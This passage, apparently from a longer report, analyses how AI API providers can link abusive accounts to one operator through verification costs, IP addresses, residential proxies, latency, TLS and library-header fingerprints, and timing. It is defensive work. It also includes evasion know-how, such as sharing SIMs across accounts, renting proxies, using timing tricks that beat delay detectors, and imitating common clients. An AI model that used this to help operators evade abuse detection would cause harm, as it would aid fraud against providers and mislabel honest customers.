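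The share of customers who are abusive may be well below one in six, because one person can open many accounts. Stripe's speaker described a single user with more than 86,000 accounts at one AI company. If that company had 600,000 sign-ups and one in six were abusive, this user would account for 86 per cent of the abusive sign-ups. The one-in-six figure also covers free tiers and trials, so it is weak evidence about paying API customers.

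AI companies have a plausible financial incentive to block abusive free trials. Lin and Wang report that Radar blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months, saving an estimated $4.4 million in computing costs, or about $8 per trial. Cursor's costs for free trials approached or exceeded those for some groups of paying customers. The company began requiring a card for trials, then ended them.

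### What an identity costs

Eight dollars of computing is worth far more than a basic fake account. The Twitter accounts cost a median of four cents each in 2012 and 2013. Those with a confirmed email address averaged 4.7 cents, compared with 3 cents for those without. Phone verification raised prices more. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts at 10 cents without it and at 45 cents to $1.50 with it. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts with a history on offer, at a median asking price of $157.

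Operators can lower the cost of verification by using one phone number for several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give this saving its name and work out its size. Suppose a SIM card costs *K* and can verify up to *m* accounts, and each account also needs an email address and other items of its own, at cost *c*. With a separate SIM for each, *g* accounts cost *g*(*K* + *c*). With shared SIMs they cost

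*K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*,

where ⌈*g*/*m*⌉ is the number of SIMs, rounded up. For large *g*, a provider that assumes separate SIMs overestimates the operator's cost by a factor of

(*K* + *c*)/(*K*/*m* + *c*),

which is never more than *m*. The factor is small when most of the cost is specific to each account.

Operators can also buy single-use verification codes, so sharing a SIM across accounts saves money only if a fully used SIM costs less per account than a code. Maleki and colleagues tested this with prices for Google accounts from 2013 and 2014. A code cost 14 cents, a SIM cost 14 to 42 cents and could serve at least five accounts, and the other items cost about half a cent per account. Sixty accounts would cost $8.74 with separate codes but only $2.02 to $5.38 with shared SIMs, so the estimate based on separate codes is 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. Merchants at the time sold such accounts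 for as little as 8.5 cents, less than the price of one code. This fits the theory that they shared SIMs, but they may instead have had a cheaper source of numbers.

Making verification more expensive can hurt honest customers instead of the operator. In the model with 42-cent SIMs, adding a cent to the price of a code costs an honest customer a cent and the operator nothing. A limit of three accounts per number removes the operator's saving without changing the price of a single account. With 14-cent SIMs, the limit would have to be one account per number.

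Anthropic and OpenAI also allow up to three accounts per phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives an average price of 26 cents for a US verification in the year to July 2025. If SIM prices have not changed since the older study, the formula implies that pricing each account's verification separately still overstates the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 when accounts share numbers up to this limit. Even without sharing, verifying all 24,000 accounts in the February case would cost about $6,200 at the US price. At the Japanese price, it would cost about $118,000, but an operator can choose a cheaper country unless the provider restricts the choice.

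The limit raises the operator's costs, but the provider loses most of the links that reuse would have created. Without it, an operator could register 50 accounts with one number, and all 1,225 pairs of accounts would share that number. With a limit of three accounts per number, the operator needs 17 numbers, and only 49 of those pairs share one. Maleki and colleagues note that shared resources can help defenders group accounts, but that sharing may be invisible and does not prove common control.

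Much of the sharing is invisible to any single provider. According to the Cambridge researchers, one SIM can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and vendors recover its cost from popular services such as Facebook and Telegram before selling verifications for the rest, so an AI company may see each number only once. AI companies and other platforms can sometimes recognise virtual numbers by their metadata, which largely explains why one big vendor's verifications for US Facebook accounts worked only 21 per cent of the time while another's worked over 90 per cent of the time. Numbers on physical SIMs are harder to detect because they look much like any other customer's.

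Bans can make bought accounts unreliable for a while. After Twitter suspended 95 per cent of the merchants' accounts, Thomas and colleagues ordered about 14,000 more and found that 90 per cent were already suspended. Two weeks later the share had fallen to 54 per cent, and prices had not noticeably risen.

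## IP addresses, network operators and residential proxies

An operator who buys a separate card and phone number for every account must still send each request from an IP address. The operator can't make up this address like a billing name, because the provider's response has to reach it. But renting other people's addresses is cheap, so a provider needs to know what it can still infer from an address match when the customer is trying to hide.

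### What an address shows

Five regional registries allocate internet addresses in large ranges and publish records of who holds them. An AI provider can use these records and a location database to compare accounts at several levels.

| Level | What a match suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact address, such as 203.0.113.57 | Same home, office or server, if the times are close | Shared network, proxy, or a new holder of the address |
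| Neighbouring block, such as the 256 addresses that begin with 203.0.113 | Same local network or hosting company | Unrelated customers of one internet provider |
| Autonomous system | Same telecom company, cloud provider or institution | Millions of other customers, if the operator is large |
| Type of network | Same habit of using home, mobile or data-centre connections | Most customers use one of these |
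| Country | Same market or time zone | Ordinary chance |

*What two accounts have in common when their addresses match at each level.*

An autonomous system is a set of internet addresses that one network operator runs. As with card issuers, a match on a small network is much stronger evidence of a single actor than a match on a large one. Two accounts at the same address also share an address block, an operator and a country, so the provider should count only the narrowest match.

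The registries do not record whether an address serves a home, so the provider has to infer the type of network. In *Resident Evil* (2019), a study of proxy services, Mi, Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on 35 features of registry and domain-name records. For example, blocks of non-residential addresses hosted an average of 5.49 web domains per address, compared with 0.016 for residential ones. About 96 per cent of the addresses that the classifier labelled residential were residential, and it found 97 per cent of the residential addresses in the test data.

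Even a correct label can mislead, because registry data may point to a consumer network for addresses that no household uses. Some proxy companies rent residential addresses in bulk from internet providers, according to Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*. DomainTools describes a proxy service called RESNET that got address blocks from US mobile phone companies by misrepresenting what it wanted them for. By 2019 it controlled more than 70,000 addresses.

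IPv6, the newer address format, uses 128-bit addresses instead of IPv4's 32-bit ones and needs a different comparison. Internet providers usually give a household an IPv6 prefix, the fixed first part of the address, and each device chooses the rest. Many devices change their part daily for privacy, so two accounts on one laptop may never show the same full address. Comparing only the first 64 bits avoids most of these missed matches. However, some households hold a 56-bit prefix, which contains 256 networks with 64-bit prefixes, so an AI provider that compares 64 bits could miss two accounts in the same house. Comparing a much shorter prefix would start to match neighbours. The laptop may also use IPv4 for one account and IPv6 for the other, which leaves only the network operator and the location to compare.

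### When the match occurs

Internet providers reassign home addresses, so two accounts that used one address three weeks apart may belong to different customers. If two strangers each get a new address every day from the same pool, then over 30 days there are 30 × 30 = 900 pairs of addresses that could match, but only 30 of those pairs fall on the same day. A same-day match is therefore 30 times less likely by chance than a match at any time in the month, so it gives 4.9 bits more evidence that one actor runs both accounts. If the addresses change hourly, a same-hour match gives 9.5 bits more evidence than a match at any time in the month.

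These gains depend on same-actor pairs matching just as often in the shorter window. An operator who rotates between accounts will produce fewer same-hour matches, which lowers *m*, and each halving of *m* removes one bit of evidence. A shorter window also helps much less on networks that put many users behind one address at the same moment, such as those of offices and mobile carriers.

A sequence of shared addresses can be much stronger evidence than any single match. Two strangers might both use a café's Wi-Fi at noon, but they are unlikely to both move from the same home connection to the café, then to the same mobile network and hotel. If each match had a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring by coincidence, three of them would add almost 40 bits of evidence.

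That sum is valid only if the matches are independent, and often they are not. When an internet provider changes a household's IP address, everyone in the house switches to the new one at the same time, so the second match adds almost no evidence to the first. It is better evidence when two accounts move together from one network operator to another, because such a move follows a person or a device instead of a router.

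### How residential proxies work

A residential proxy service sends its customers' traffic out through home internet connections. *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Software on a home device opens a connection to the proxy company's gateway and waits. When a customer sends a request, the gateway passes it to one of these devices, called the exit, which connects to the destination. If the destination is an AI provider, it sees only the exit's address.

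Customers can often choose how long to keep an exit. Mi and colleagues found that some services switched exits after every request, while others offered "sticky" sessions that kept the same exit for a set period, typically one to ten minutes, unless it went offline. An account that changes exits with every request could appear in dozens of cities within an hour and share no address with the operator's other accounts.

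*How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the proxy software reaches homes through products such as streaming boxes, phone apps, browser extensions and pirated games. Some people install it knowingly in return for payment, while others buy devices without knowing they contain it. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that one Chinese manufacturer shipped more than 1.3 million TV boxes with malware that let several proxy services sell the owners' IP addresses.

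*Resident Evil* was the first large measurement of residential proxy services. In 2017 Mi and colleagues spent $2,800 on subscriptions to five services, sent 62 million requests through them to their own servers and recorded 6.18 million exit addresses. Their classifier labelled 95 per cent of these as residential. Blocking known exits was nearly useless, because only 2.2 per cent appeared on any blacklist and 90 per cent relayed traffic for no more than 870 seconds. When a blacklist added an exit after the researchers had seen it, the average delay was 22 days.

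Recent figures suggest that this has not changed much. IPinfo's *Inside Japan's Residential Proxy Networks and the Challenges of Detecting Abuse* counted about 461,000 Japanese IPv4 addresses on offer through proxy services in the 30 days to 8 November 2026, and saw 41 per cent of them on only one day. It estimates that Japan has 1.09 per cent of the world total, which implies about 42 million addresses worldwide. IPinfo sells proxy-detection data. It counts addresses, not homes, so one household may appear many times. It also warns that an address from an old list may since have passed to an innocent customer.

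Takedowns have removed millions of devices without making exits scarce. In July 2026 the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, a network of at least two million devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) notes that proxy companies respond to such losses by buying capacity from competitors. IPinfo's global count fell by only about 3 per cent between August and November, although the November count was probably too early to show the full effect of the action against the TV boxes at the start of that month.

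Proxies are also cheap. SocksEscort, a service that ran on hacked routers until police closed it in March 2026, charged $200 a month for 5,000 proxies, according to The Hacker News' *Authorities Disrupt SocksEscort Proxy Botnet Exploiting 369,000 IPs Across 163 Countries* (2026). That is 4 cents per address, less than a sixth of the price of a US phone verification, though the charge recurs monthly. At this rate, a separate address for each of the 24,000 accounts in the February case would cost about $1,000 a month. SocksEscort might not have been able to supply that many. It advertised over 35,900 proxies in December 2025 but listed only about 8,000 infected routers two months later.

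### Accounts that use the same proxy service

Rotation hides the operator's own address, but the exit addresses still come from a particular pool. If one customer in 1,000 uses a proxy service, and an operator uses it for every account, finding that two accounts share the service adds about 10 bits of evidence that one actor controls both. In the earlier worked example, that would leave the odds of common control at about 1 to 20 when comparing one account with a seed, and about 1 to 400,000 when searching over all pairs.

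Two unrelated customers of a proxy service can share an individual exit by chance, especially if the pool is small. Suppose each uses 100 random exits in a month. The expected number they share is 100 × 100 divided by the size of the pool. For a pool of two million, that is 0.005, so only about one such pair in 200 would have an exit in common. In a pool of 8,000, they would share 1.25 exits on average. Even at a large service, the pool can be small if both customers ask for exits in the same city.

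Google's investigators have seen this sharing among malicious users. In one week of June 2026, they observed 316 distinct clusters of threat activity on suspected NetNut exits. Over seven days in January, more than 550 threat groups used another network, IPIDEA, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Some of the groups were from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Two customers of one proxy service can therefore use the same exits, and misuse them in similar ways, without being controlled by the same actor.

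An AI provider often can't tell which proxy service an account uses. Mi and colleagues found that requests they sent through one company, IAPS, exited from a competitor's network. NetNut let other brands resell its exits under their own names, and IPinfo found that the average Japanese exit was available through about five services, with nearly 18 per cent available through ten or more. An AI provider can narrow the choice by looking for a service that offers all of an account's exits, but this fails when one service resells another's entire pool.

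Sharing a sequence of exits is stronger evidence of a link between two accounts than sharing a single exit. If both accounts send their traffic through one sticky session, they will leave exit X at the same moment and reappear at exit Y. Two strangers using X when it goes offline will also leave together, but a large service is unlikely to move them to the same new exit. Repeated joint moves therefore link both accounts to whoever controls the session. That may be a relay, so the prompts could still come from different customers.

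A simultaneous change of network is much weaker evidence that accounts belong to one actor just after a proxy service is taken down. Thousands of the service's customers must find a replacement within days, and many may choose the same competitor. A system that gives a high score to accounts that move together would then link many unrelated customers, unless the AI provider lowers the weight of this signal for that period.

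Residential proxies also create an exception to the rule about same-hour matches. A family whose TV box serves as an exit may have its own AI account. The family's requests then come from the same address in the same hour as those of the operator who rented the exit, so the family and the operator look strongly linked by address alone.

### Network delay

Network delay can often distinguish the operator's traffic from the family's, because the operator's messages travel farther. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer in India who reaches a server in the United States through a proxy in Canada. The proxy answers a low-level ping, and the round trip takes 35 milliseconds. A ping that the customer's browser has to answer goes on to India and takes 250 milliseconds. The 215-millisecond difference suggests a proxy, since a direct connection should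 show almost none.

Programs that use an API don't run the browser code needed for this test, but encryption allows a similar one. As Ali and colleagues explain, the basic connection (TCP) ends at the proxy's exit, while the encrypted session (TLS) continues to the proxy's customer. A provider can therefore compare how long each takes to set up. If the customer is a relay, the encrypted session ends at the relay's own server, and the provider can't learn anything from the difference in setup times about the people behind the relay.

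Delay is also a poor guide to location, because it only sets a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a round trip takes 35 milliseconds, the other end is at most 3,500 kilometres away. A customer with that delay to a server in the United States can't be in India. A round trip of 250 milliseconds is long enough to reach anywhere on Earth, but a slow connection in the next town can take just as long. The provider can therefore show that a customer is too close to be in the claimed country, but not which distant country a customer is in.

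Ramesh and colleagues set their threshold at a difference of 50 milliseconds and wrongly flagged 2 of 210 direct connections. They report missing 2.9 per cent of proxied connections, but this figure apparently leaves out proxies close to the user. Among connections through VPNs, which hide a customer's address much as proxies do, 11 per cent fell below the threshold in their own tests and 36 per cent did among volunteers, who connected from 37 countries. An operator who picks nearby exits is therefore much harder to detect, but can no longer appear to be in another country.

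The proxy company can also hide the difference by controlling when its exits send packets. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, this cut a delay-based detector's catch rate for proxied connections from 99 per cent to 8 per cent. They noted that nobody had yet seen proxy services use such sophisticated evasion, perhaps because few networks try to detect them. Their method uses broader patterns in the size and timing of packets. Using the traffic a website can see, it caught 98 per cent of proxied connections and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 per cent of direct ones.

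Those results come from a single proxy app, EarnApp, and the direct connections came from simulated browsing, so error rates among real API customers may be higher. Even a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent matters when proxies are rare. If 1 per cent of a million connections use a proxy, the method would flag 9,800 correctly and 1,980 wrongly. If only 0.1 per cent use one, about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. Ali and colleagues report that their method also withstands manipulation, but that result is for internet providers, which can see traffic entering and leaving the home, while an AI company sees only the traffic that leaves.

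Detection may get harder still. TrendAI's *The Rise of Residential Proxies* predicts that proxy companies will load software onto home devices to run tasks there, as some already do. If a device composed and sent the API requests itself, both the basic connection and the encrypted session would end in the home, so the extra delay would disappear.

Even a perfect detector would show only that a connection uses a proxy. Many honest customers use a VPN or proxy for privacy or work, and two accounts with the same suspicious delay may have nothing else in common.

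### Connections without the proxy

An operator who almost always uses proxies may connect without one for a few minutes while setting up a new machine or when the proxy fails. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and US Cyber National Mission Force, 2026) describes QTRouter, a system that could hide the source of an attack by chaining together commercial proxies, Alibaba Cloud servers and hijacked household devices. Investigators still saw unusual client identifiers coming from IP addresses in China, and concluded that the group's staff and Chinese government personnel in four parts of the country had used the system.

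Such lapses usually expose few accounts directly. If 5 of an operator's 50 accounts each connect once from the operator's office, only 10 of the 1,225 possible pairs of accounts share that address. As with the staff profiles in the February case, the provider needs other signals to link the remaining 45 accounts. The office address can still be the most valuable evidence because it may lead to an organisation, whereas a residential proxy's exit address leads to an unrelated household.

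Requests from an organisation's IP address may not come from its staff. Cybernews' *Why is residential proxy traffic coming from the White House network?* reports that 28 residential proxy services had exits in the autonomous system of the Executive Office of the President in October and early November 2026. The security firm Layer3 Intel saw six addresses in use there, mostly in the evening, and suspected an infected device belonging to someone who worked late. A provider that received requests from those addresses might have attributed them to White House staff, when they could have come from any customer of the 28 services.

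Anthropic does not say whether the IP address correlation in the February case involved exact addresses, address blocks, proxy pools or direct connections from a laboratory. A direct connection would be much stronger evidence of who ran a campaign than a shared proxy pool, particularly if it recurred and its latency showed no sign of a relay.

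## Fingerprints of client software and devices

A residential proxy replaces the operator's IP address but usually leaves the rest of the request intact, including traces of the program that created it. A provider can summarise those traces in a fingerprint and look for the same fingerprint on other accounts. *CPU-Auth* (2026) evaluates fingerprints by their uniqueness, meaning how rarely different devices or programs share one, and by their stability over time and under deliberate interference. In a match weight, poor uniqueness raises *u* and poor stability lowers *m*.

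### The TLS opening message

A client starts an encrypted TLS session by sending a Client Hello, an unencrypted message that lists the TLS versions, ciphers and optional features (called extensions) it supports. These lists depend mainly on the program's encryption library, so Firefox and a Python script send different ones.

Engineers at Salesforce devised JA3, which turns the message into a short code. According to Salesforce's *TLS Fingerprinting with JA3 and JA3S*, JA3 writes the TLS version, ciphers, extensions, elliptic curves and curve formats as numbers, in the order the client sent them, and hashes the result to 32 characters. A client that lists extensions 0, 10 and 11 therefore gets a completely different JA3 code from one that lists 11, 10 and 0.

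JA3 depends on the order of a client's TLS extensions, so it became nearly useless for Chrome once the browser began to shuffle them. Adrian (2022) announced the change in *Intent to Ship* as a way to stop other software from relying on a fixed order. Fastly's *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation* puts the number of possible orders at nearly 15 factorial, or about 10¹², so nearly every Chrome connection has a different JA3. JA3 remains usable for clients that keep a fixed order.

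JA4, from the security company FoxIO, solves the problem by sorting the lists before hashing them. Peakhour, which sells bot detection, explains FoxIO's standard example, t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_e5627efa2ab1. The first part stands for TLS over TCP, version 1.3, a named server, 15 ciphers, 16 extensions and HTTP/2. The second is a hash of the sorted ciphers. The third is a hash of the sorted extensions, followed by the signature algorithms in the order the client sent them. JA4 ignores GREASE, the filler values that some clients insert to keep servers tolerant of unfamiliar values.

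Keeping the parts separate also allows partial matches. FoxIO describes an actor who scans the internet while constantly changing a single cipher. Each change produces a new JA3 but alters only the middle part of the JA4. GreyNoise, a company that monitors such scans, can therefore follow the actor by the first and third parts.

Sorting discards information, since two clients that list the same extensions in different fixed orders may look identical afterwards. The order is also useful for checking whether a client is really the browser named in its user agent. Peakhour's *TLS extension randomisation* suggests that shuffling may help to identify the real Chrome, because an imitation with a fixed order would produce the same JA3 every time.

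One program can have several JA4s. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) lists four for Chrome, depending on whether the browser is connecting for the first time or reconnecting, and whether it uses TCP or QUIC, a newer transport protocol. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent people, scrapers, browser-automation tools and AI web agents to their own test sites. The 1,383 visits produced 21 JA4s, and the most common JA4 for the Chrome version that people used appeared in only 45 per cent of that version's connections. A provider should therefore compare the whole set of JA4s from each account.

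Different programs can also share a JA4. In the same data, the command-line tool cURL had the same JA4 as Python requests from the web agent OpenClaw. A classifier that used only the JA4 identified the right tool 45 per cent of the time. It identified ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's cloud-based web agent, without error because no other tool in the test had the same JA4.

A shared connection can be better evidence than a shared fingerprint. Clients often reuse connections, which is why Fayolle and colleagues recorded 25 fewer Client Hellos than visits. If API keys from two accounts appear on one connection, one program holds both keys, though that program may belong to a relay.

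### HTTP settings and header order

Once the connection is secure, a client that uses HTTP/2 declares settings, such as how much data it will accept at a time, before it sends its request. Like the Client Hello, these settings vary between programs. Scrapfly's *JA3/JA4 TLS Fingerprint* mentions that Akamai, a content-delivery company, has a separate format for fingerprinting them.

Many API clients probably send no HTTP/2 settings. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Python libraries both send requests through HTTPX2, a general-purpose HTTP library. Pydantic's *httpx2 2.9.1* lists HTTP/1.1 support as standard and HTTP/2 support as an optional extra. A client that reports itself as the OpenAI or Anthropic library but uses HTTP/2 is therefore somewhat unusual, and two accounts whose clients both do this have slightly more in common than their choice of library.

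The order of the headers, the labelled lines at the top of a request, also depends on the client's code. FoxIO's JA4H summarises an HTTP request much as JA4 summarises a Client Hello. A provider has to capture the header order before its own software discards it. *JA4Plus*, a fingerprinting library for the Go programming language, omits JA4H because the original header order is not readily available to a server written in Go.

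### What official libraries report

Official client libraries send details about the system they run on. In early 2026, Anthropic's Python library sent six headers that gave the programming language, library version, operating system, processor architecture, Python implementation and Python version, according to Supermodel Tools' *platform_headers()*. OpenAI's library has sent the same six. A developer who noticed them while debugging asked how to opt out in *System data*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The developer's headers showed a Mac with an arm64 processor, Python 3.11.7 and version 1.12.0 of the library.

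The headers have the same names because the same company, Stainless, generated both libraries. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Just Bought a Developer Tool Used by OpenAI, Google* reports that Google and Cloudflare also used Stainless's tools. Anthropic bought the company in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Other headers show how the customer has configured the library. OpenAI's *feat(client): send X-Stainless-Read-Timeout header* (2025) added a header giving the number of seconds the program will wait for data, and Mintlify describes another that counts retries. OpenAI's default general timeout is ten minutes, so a program that waits 47 seconds is unusual. NewReleases' *pypi anthropic 0.110.0* (2026) shows that Anthropic was still maintaining another header, x-stainless-helper, in its library in June.

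The libraries change quickly. *OpenAI Python SDK 3.0.0*, a forum thread of 11 August 2026, discusses the version of OpenAI's library that introduced HTTPX2. *Anthropic Python SDK 1.0 Migration* (Crosley, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched to HTTPX2 on 20 August. By 28 October, OpenAI had reached version 3.41.0. If OpenAI skipped no numbers, it released a version about every two days.

Frequent releases make the version number more useful for linking. Two unrelated customers who installed the library in different weeks will usually report different versions. An operator who copies one software image to every machine will report the same version from every account, and the version will change on all the accounts together when the operator rebuilds the image. A shared version is weaker evidence when it is the newest one, because many companies install updates automatically.

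### How many bits a client fingerprint carries

API traffic has no screen size or fonts to compare, and usually no cookies. Thousands of customers run the same library on much the same Linux servers. If a fraction *p* of unrelated accounts have a certain fingerprint, observing it gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. The average over all fingerprints is the entropy,

*H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*).

The following shares are illustrative. The last column gives the match weight, log₂(*m*/*p*), with *m* at 0.9 as in the earlier worked example.

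| Client | Share of unrelated accounts | Information in bits | Match weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library on Linux | 40% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| JavaScript library on Linux | 25% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Python library on a Mac | 15% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Direct calls without an official library | 10% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Java library on Linux | 9% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Each of 1,000 rare setups | 0.001% | 16.6 | 16.5 |

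*Common clients reveal little, while a rare setup can reveal more than a shared address block did in the earlier example.*

Multiplying each share by its information and adding the results gives

0.53 + 0.50 + 0.41 + 0.33 + 0.31 + 0.17 = 2.25 bits.

On average, the fingerprint narrows the pool of candidate accounts about as much as knowing which of five equally common clients an account uses. Two unrelated accounts would have the same fingerprint 26 per cent of the time.

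The average hides how much more useful a rare setup is than a common one for finding an operator's other accounts. Suppose an investigator starts from one seed account among a million, and its operator controls 49 others. If the seed uses the most common client, about 400,000 unrelated accounts match it. If it uses one of the rare setups, about 10 unrelated accounts match, along with 44 of the operator's 49, so the odds that a matching account belongs to the operator are better than 4 to 1.

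A setup can be rare even if each of its parts is common. But headers can carry overlapping information, like the incubator's card and address, in which case their bits can't simply be added. If nearly all Macs report an arm64 processor, that header adds almost nothing to the 2.7 bits from knowing that the client runs on a Mac.

Clients that are misconfigured, or that customers have altered for privacy, are often the most distinctive. For example, a reply in the *System data* thread shows how to replace the processor header with the word "private". Hardly any customer would send that value, so if two accounts did, a naive system would treat the match as strong evidence of a common actor, even though the owners may only have read the same thread.

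### Browsers and devices at sign-up

Customers generally create accounts and manage API keys on a web page, where scripts can read details such as the browser version, screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. A provider should score this browser fingerprint separately from the client fingerprint of the API traffic, because a customer may sign up on a laptop and call the API from a server. If the account was bought, the browser used at registration was the seller's, so later visits to the web console are better evidence about the buyer.

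Browser fingerprints are more distinctive than those of API clients, though how distinctive is uncertain. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, notes that estimates of uniqueness depend on the size of the dataset and may not hold for other devices or populations. A fingerprint shared by one visitor in 10,000 would match about 100 visitors in a million. The same review reports that 80 per cent of browser fingerprints change within ten days.

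Adding attributes makes a fingerprint more distinctive but less stable. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (2026) measured this with WebGPU, which gives web pages access to the graphics processor. Among 80 browsers that returned with the same stored identifier, the static WebGPU signature stayed the same for all 80. A signature from active tests stayed the same for 57, one from conventional browser attributes for 62, and the combination for only 45. If the active and conventional signatures changed independently, about 44 combinations would have stayed the same. The study covered repeat runs but no planned series of browser or driver updates, so stability over months is probably lower.

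A provider can avoid part of this problem by storing the attributes separately and comparing them one by one. After a browser update, one attribute stops matching but the others still do, whereas a single hash of all the attributes would change completely.

*FP-Agent* (2026) found that AI agents operating a browser on a user's own computer had about as many distinct fingerprints as there were test machines, so the fingerprints mostly reflected the machines. If an operator has such an agent register 20 accounts on one laptop, all 20 will probably carry that laptop's fingerprint.

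Cloud-based agents can have the opposite effect. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, so two strangers who let it fill in a sign-up form could appear to share an unusual computer. The cloud version of BrowserUse, another agent, reported between 2 and 64 cores, so one customer's sign-ups could look like the work of many people.

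In this study, a classifier using only browser attributes identified the tool behind a visit 93 per cent of the time, and one using network, TLS and browser data reached 99 per cent. These figures measure how well the method recognises software. The study did not test whether the method could distinguish two owners of the same tool, and its local tests ran on two similar Linux machines.

### Imitation and consistency checks

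Many of these signals come from the client, so an operator can change them. In the illustrative figures, replacing a rare setup with a convincing imitation of the most common one cuts the weight of a match from 16.5 bits to 1.2. But the imitation has to cover every layer, and someone has to update it as the original changes.

Software that only partly imitates a browser can give contradictory information about itself. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) gives the example of a client that claims to be Chrome on an iPhone or iPad but sends the Client Hello of a different encryption library. The web agent Crawl4AI put an older browser version in its headers, which Fayolle and colleagues detected by comparing the header with what the browser reported to a script. Crawl4AI's stealth mode also gave a permission setting a value that does not exist in real browsers. Google's reCAPTCHA blocked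 Crawl4AI in stealth mode but let the ordinary version through.

Similar checks work on API requests. OpenAI's current library needs Python 3.10 or later, so a request that reports library version 3.41.0 and Python 3.9 probably has altered headers. A provider can also record which Client Hellos and header orders each library version normally produces, then look for requests that don't match.

Honest customers produce contradictions too. OpenAI lets developers replace the part of its library that makes connections, and some companies' security systems decrypt and re-encrypt outgoing traffic, which gives every program in the company the same Client Hello. A contradiction alone is therefore poor evidence of abuse. It helps link two accounts when it is rare and both accounts have it, unless it comes from a tool that anyone can download.

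An operator may instead use a different client for each account. This lowers *m*, but the operator must then maintain several clients, each common enough not to attract attention.

### What a proxy or gateway changes

A residential proxy passes the encrypted session through unaltered, so the client's Client Hello reaches the provider intact even when the IP address changes. Two accounts that never share an exit address can therefore still share a rare client. A gateway or relay opens its own session to the provider, which then receives the Client Hello of the gateway or relay instead of the original client's.

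| Layer | Through a residential proxy | Through a gateway or relay |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The exit's | The gateway's or its proxy's |
| Client Hello, JA3 and JA4 | The customer's | The gateway's |
| HTTP settings and header order | The customer's | The gateway's |
| Library headers | The customer's | Passed on, replaced or removed |
| Browser at sign-up | The customer's | That of whoever registered the gateway's account |
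| Prompt | The customer's | Usually the customer's |

*Whose characteristics the provider sees at each layer.*

When a gateway passes on its customers' library headers, they conflict with the gateway's Client Hello. For example, a request may have the headers of a Python library but the Client Hello of the gateway. All the gateway's customers may show the same mismatch, which can cause false links between their accounts. A provider can reduce these errors by learning the fingerprint of each large gateway. The library headers may still help to distinguish the gateway's customers from one another.

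The provider's own defences can cause the same loss. Some of Fayolle and colleagues' test sites sat behind Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites. For simple tools such as cURL and wget, the researchers' server sometimes received a connection from Cloudflare instead of one from the tool. The two tools shared one JA4, which was probably Cloudflare's. An AI company that uses such a service has to take fingerprints where the customer's connection arrives. Cloudflare's *JA3/JA4 fingerprint* documents both methods as part of its bot-detection tools.

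## Timing: accounts that act together or take turns

Accounts that each have their own card, address and client software can still be linked by when they send requests. If one program runs all the accounts, it sets those times, so the accounts' activity becomes statistically related. The accounts may act together, or they may take turns because a limited number of processes move between them. Researchers had studied the first pattern on social networks years earlier.

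### Lockstep on social networks

Much of the early work was done at Facebook, where sellers of fake popularity made groups of accounts Like the same Pages, the public profiles of companies and other organisations. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defined lockstep as at least *n* users Liking the same *m* Pages, with the Likes for any one Page falling within a time window of fixed length. The window can fall on a different date for each Page, so a seller can't avoid detection by waiting a month between Pages.

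This definition limits how much a group can do, even if each account stays within its own limits. With the paper's illustrative values of 20 users, five Pages and one week, a seller with 1,000 accounts can use all of them on four Pages. On each additional Page, only 19 accounts can act in any one week without completing a forbidden group. For 100 Pages, that allows 5,824 Likes in the first week, out of a possible 100,000.

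Investigators examined 22 of the clusters that CopyCatch caught in February 2013 and found fraudulent Likes in all of them. Only five clusters consisted of fake accounts. The Likes in the other 17 came from malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen passwords or deception, so the accounts probably belonged to real people. The lockstep timing showed that the Likes were under common control without showing who owned the accounts, and an AI provider would face the same problem with stolen API keys.

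Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in. In their system, SynchroTrap, two actions match if they involve the same object, such as an IP address or a Page, and occur within a matching window of, say, an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If one account has 40 actions, the other has 50, and 30 match, the similarity is

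30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5.

SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts that scores above a threshold, then groups all accounts connected by a chain of links into one cluster. A longer matching window catches more loosely coordinated accounts, but also produces more chance matches and more pairs to compare. Facebook kept its own settings secret.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff judged over 99 per cent of a random sample to be malicious, and the company's other detectors had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts. The reviewers checked whether accounts were malicious, not whether they shared an operator, so the 99 per cent figure doesn't directly measure how accurately SynchroTrap linked accounts. Facebook also discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, which would exclude the 50-account operator in the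 earlier worked example.

API accounts don't Like Facebook Pages, so a provider comparing when accounts act would need some other shared object, perhaps an IP address or a repeated prompt. If it compared timing alone, any two busy accounts would match almost constantly.

### Innocent reasons for acting together

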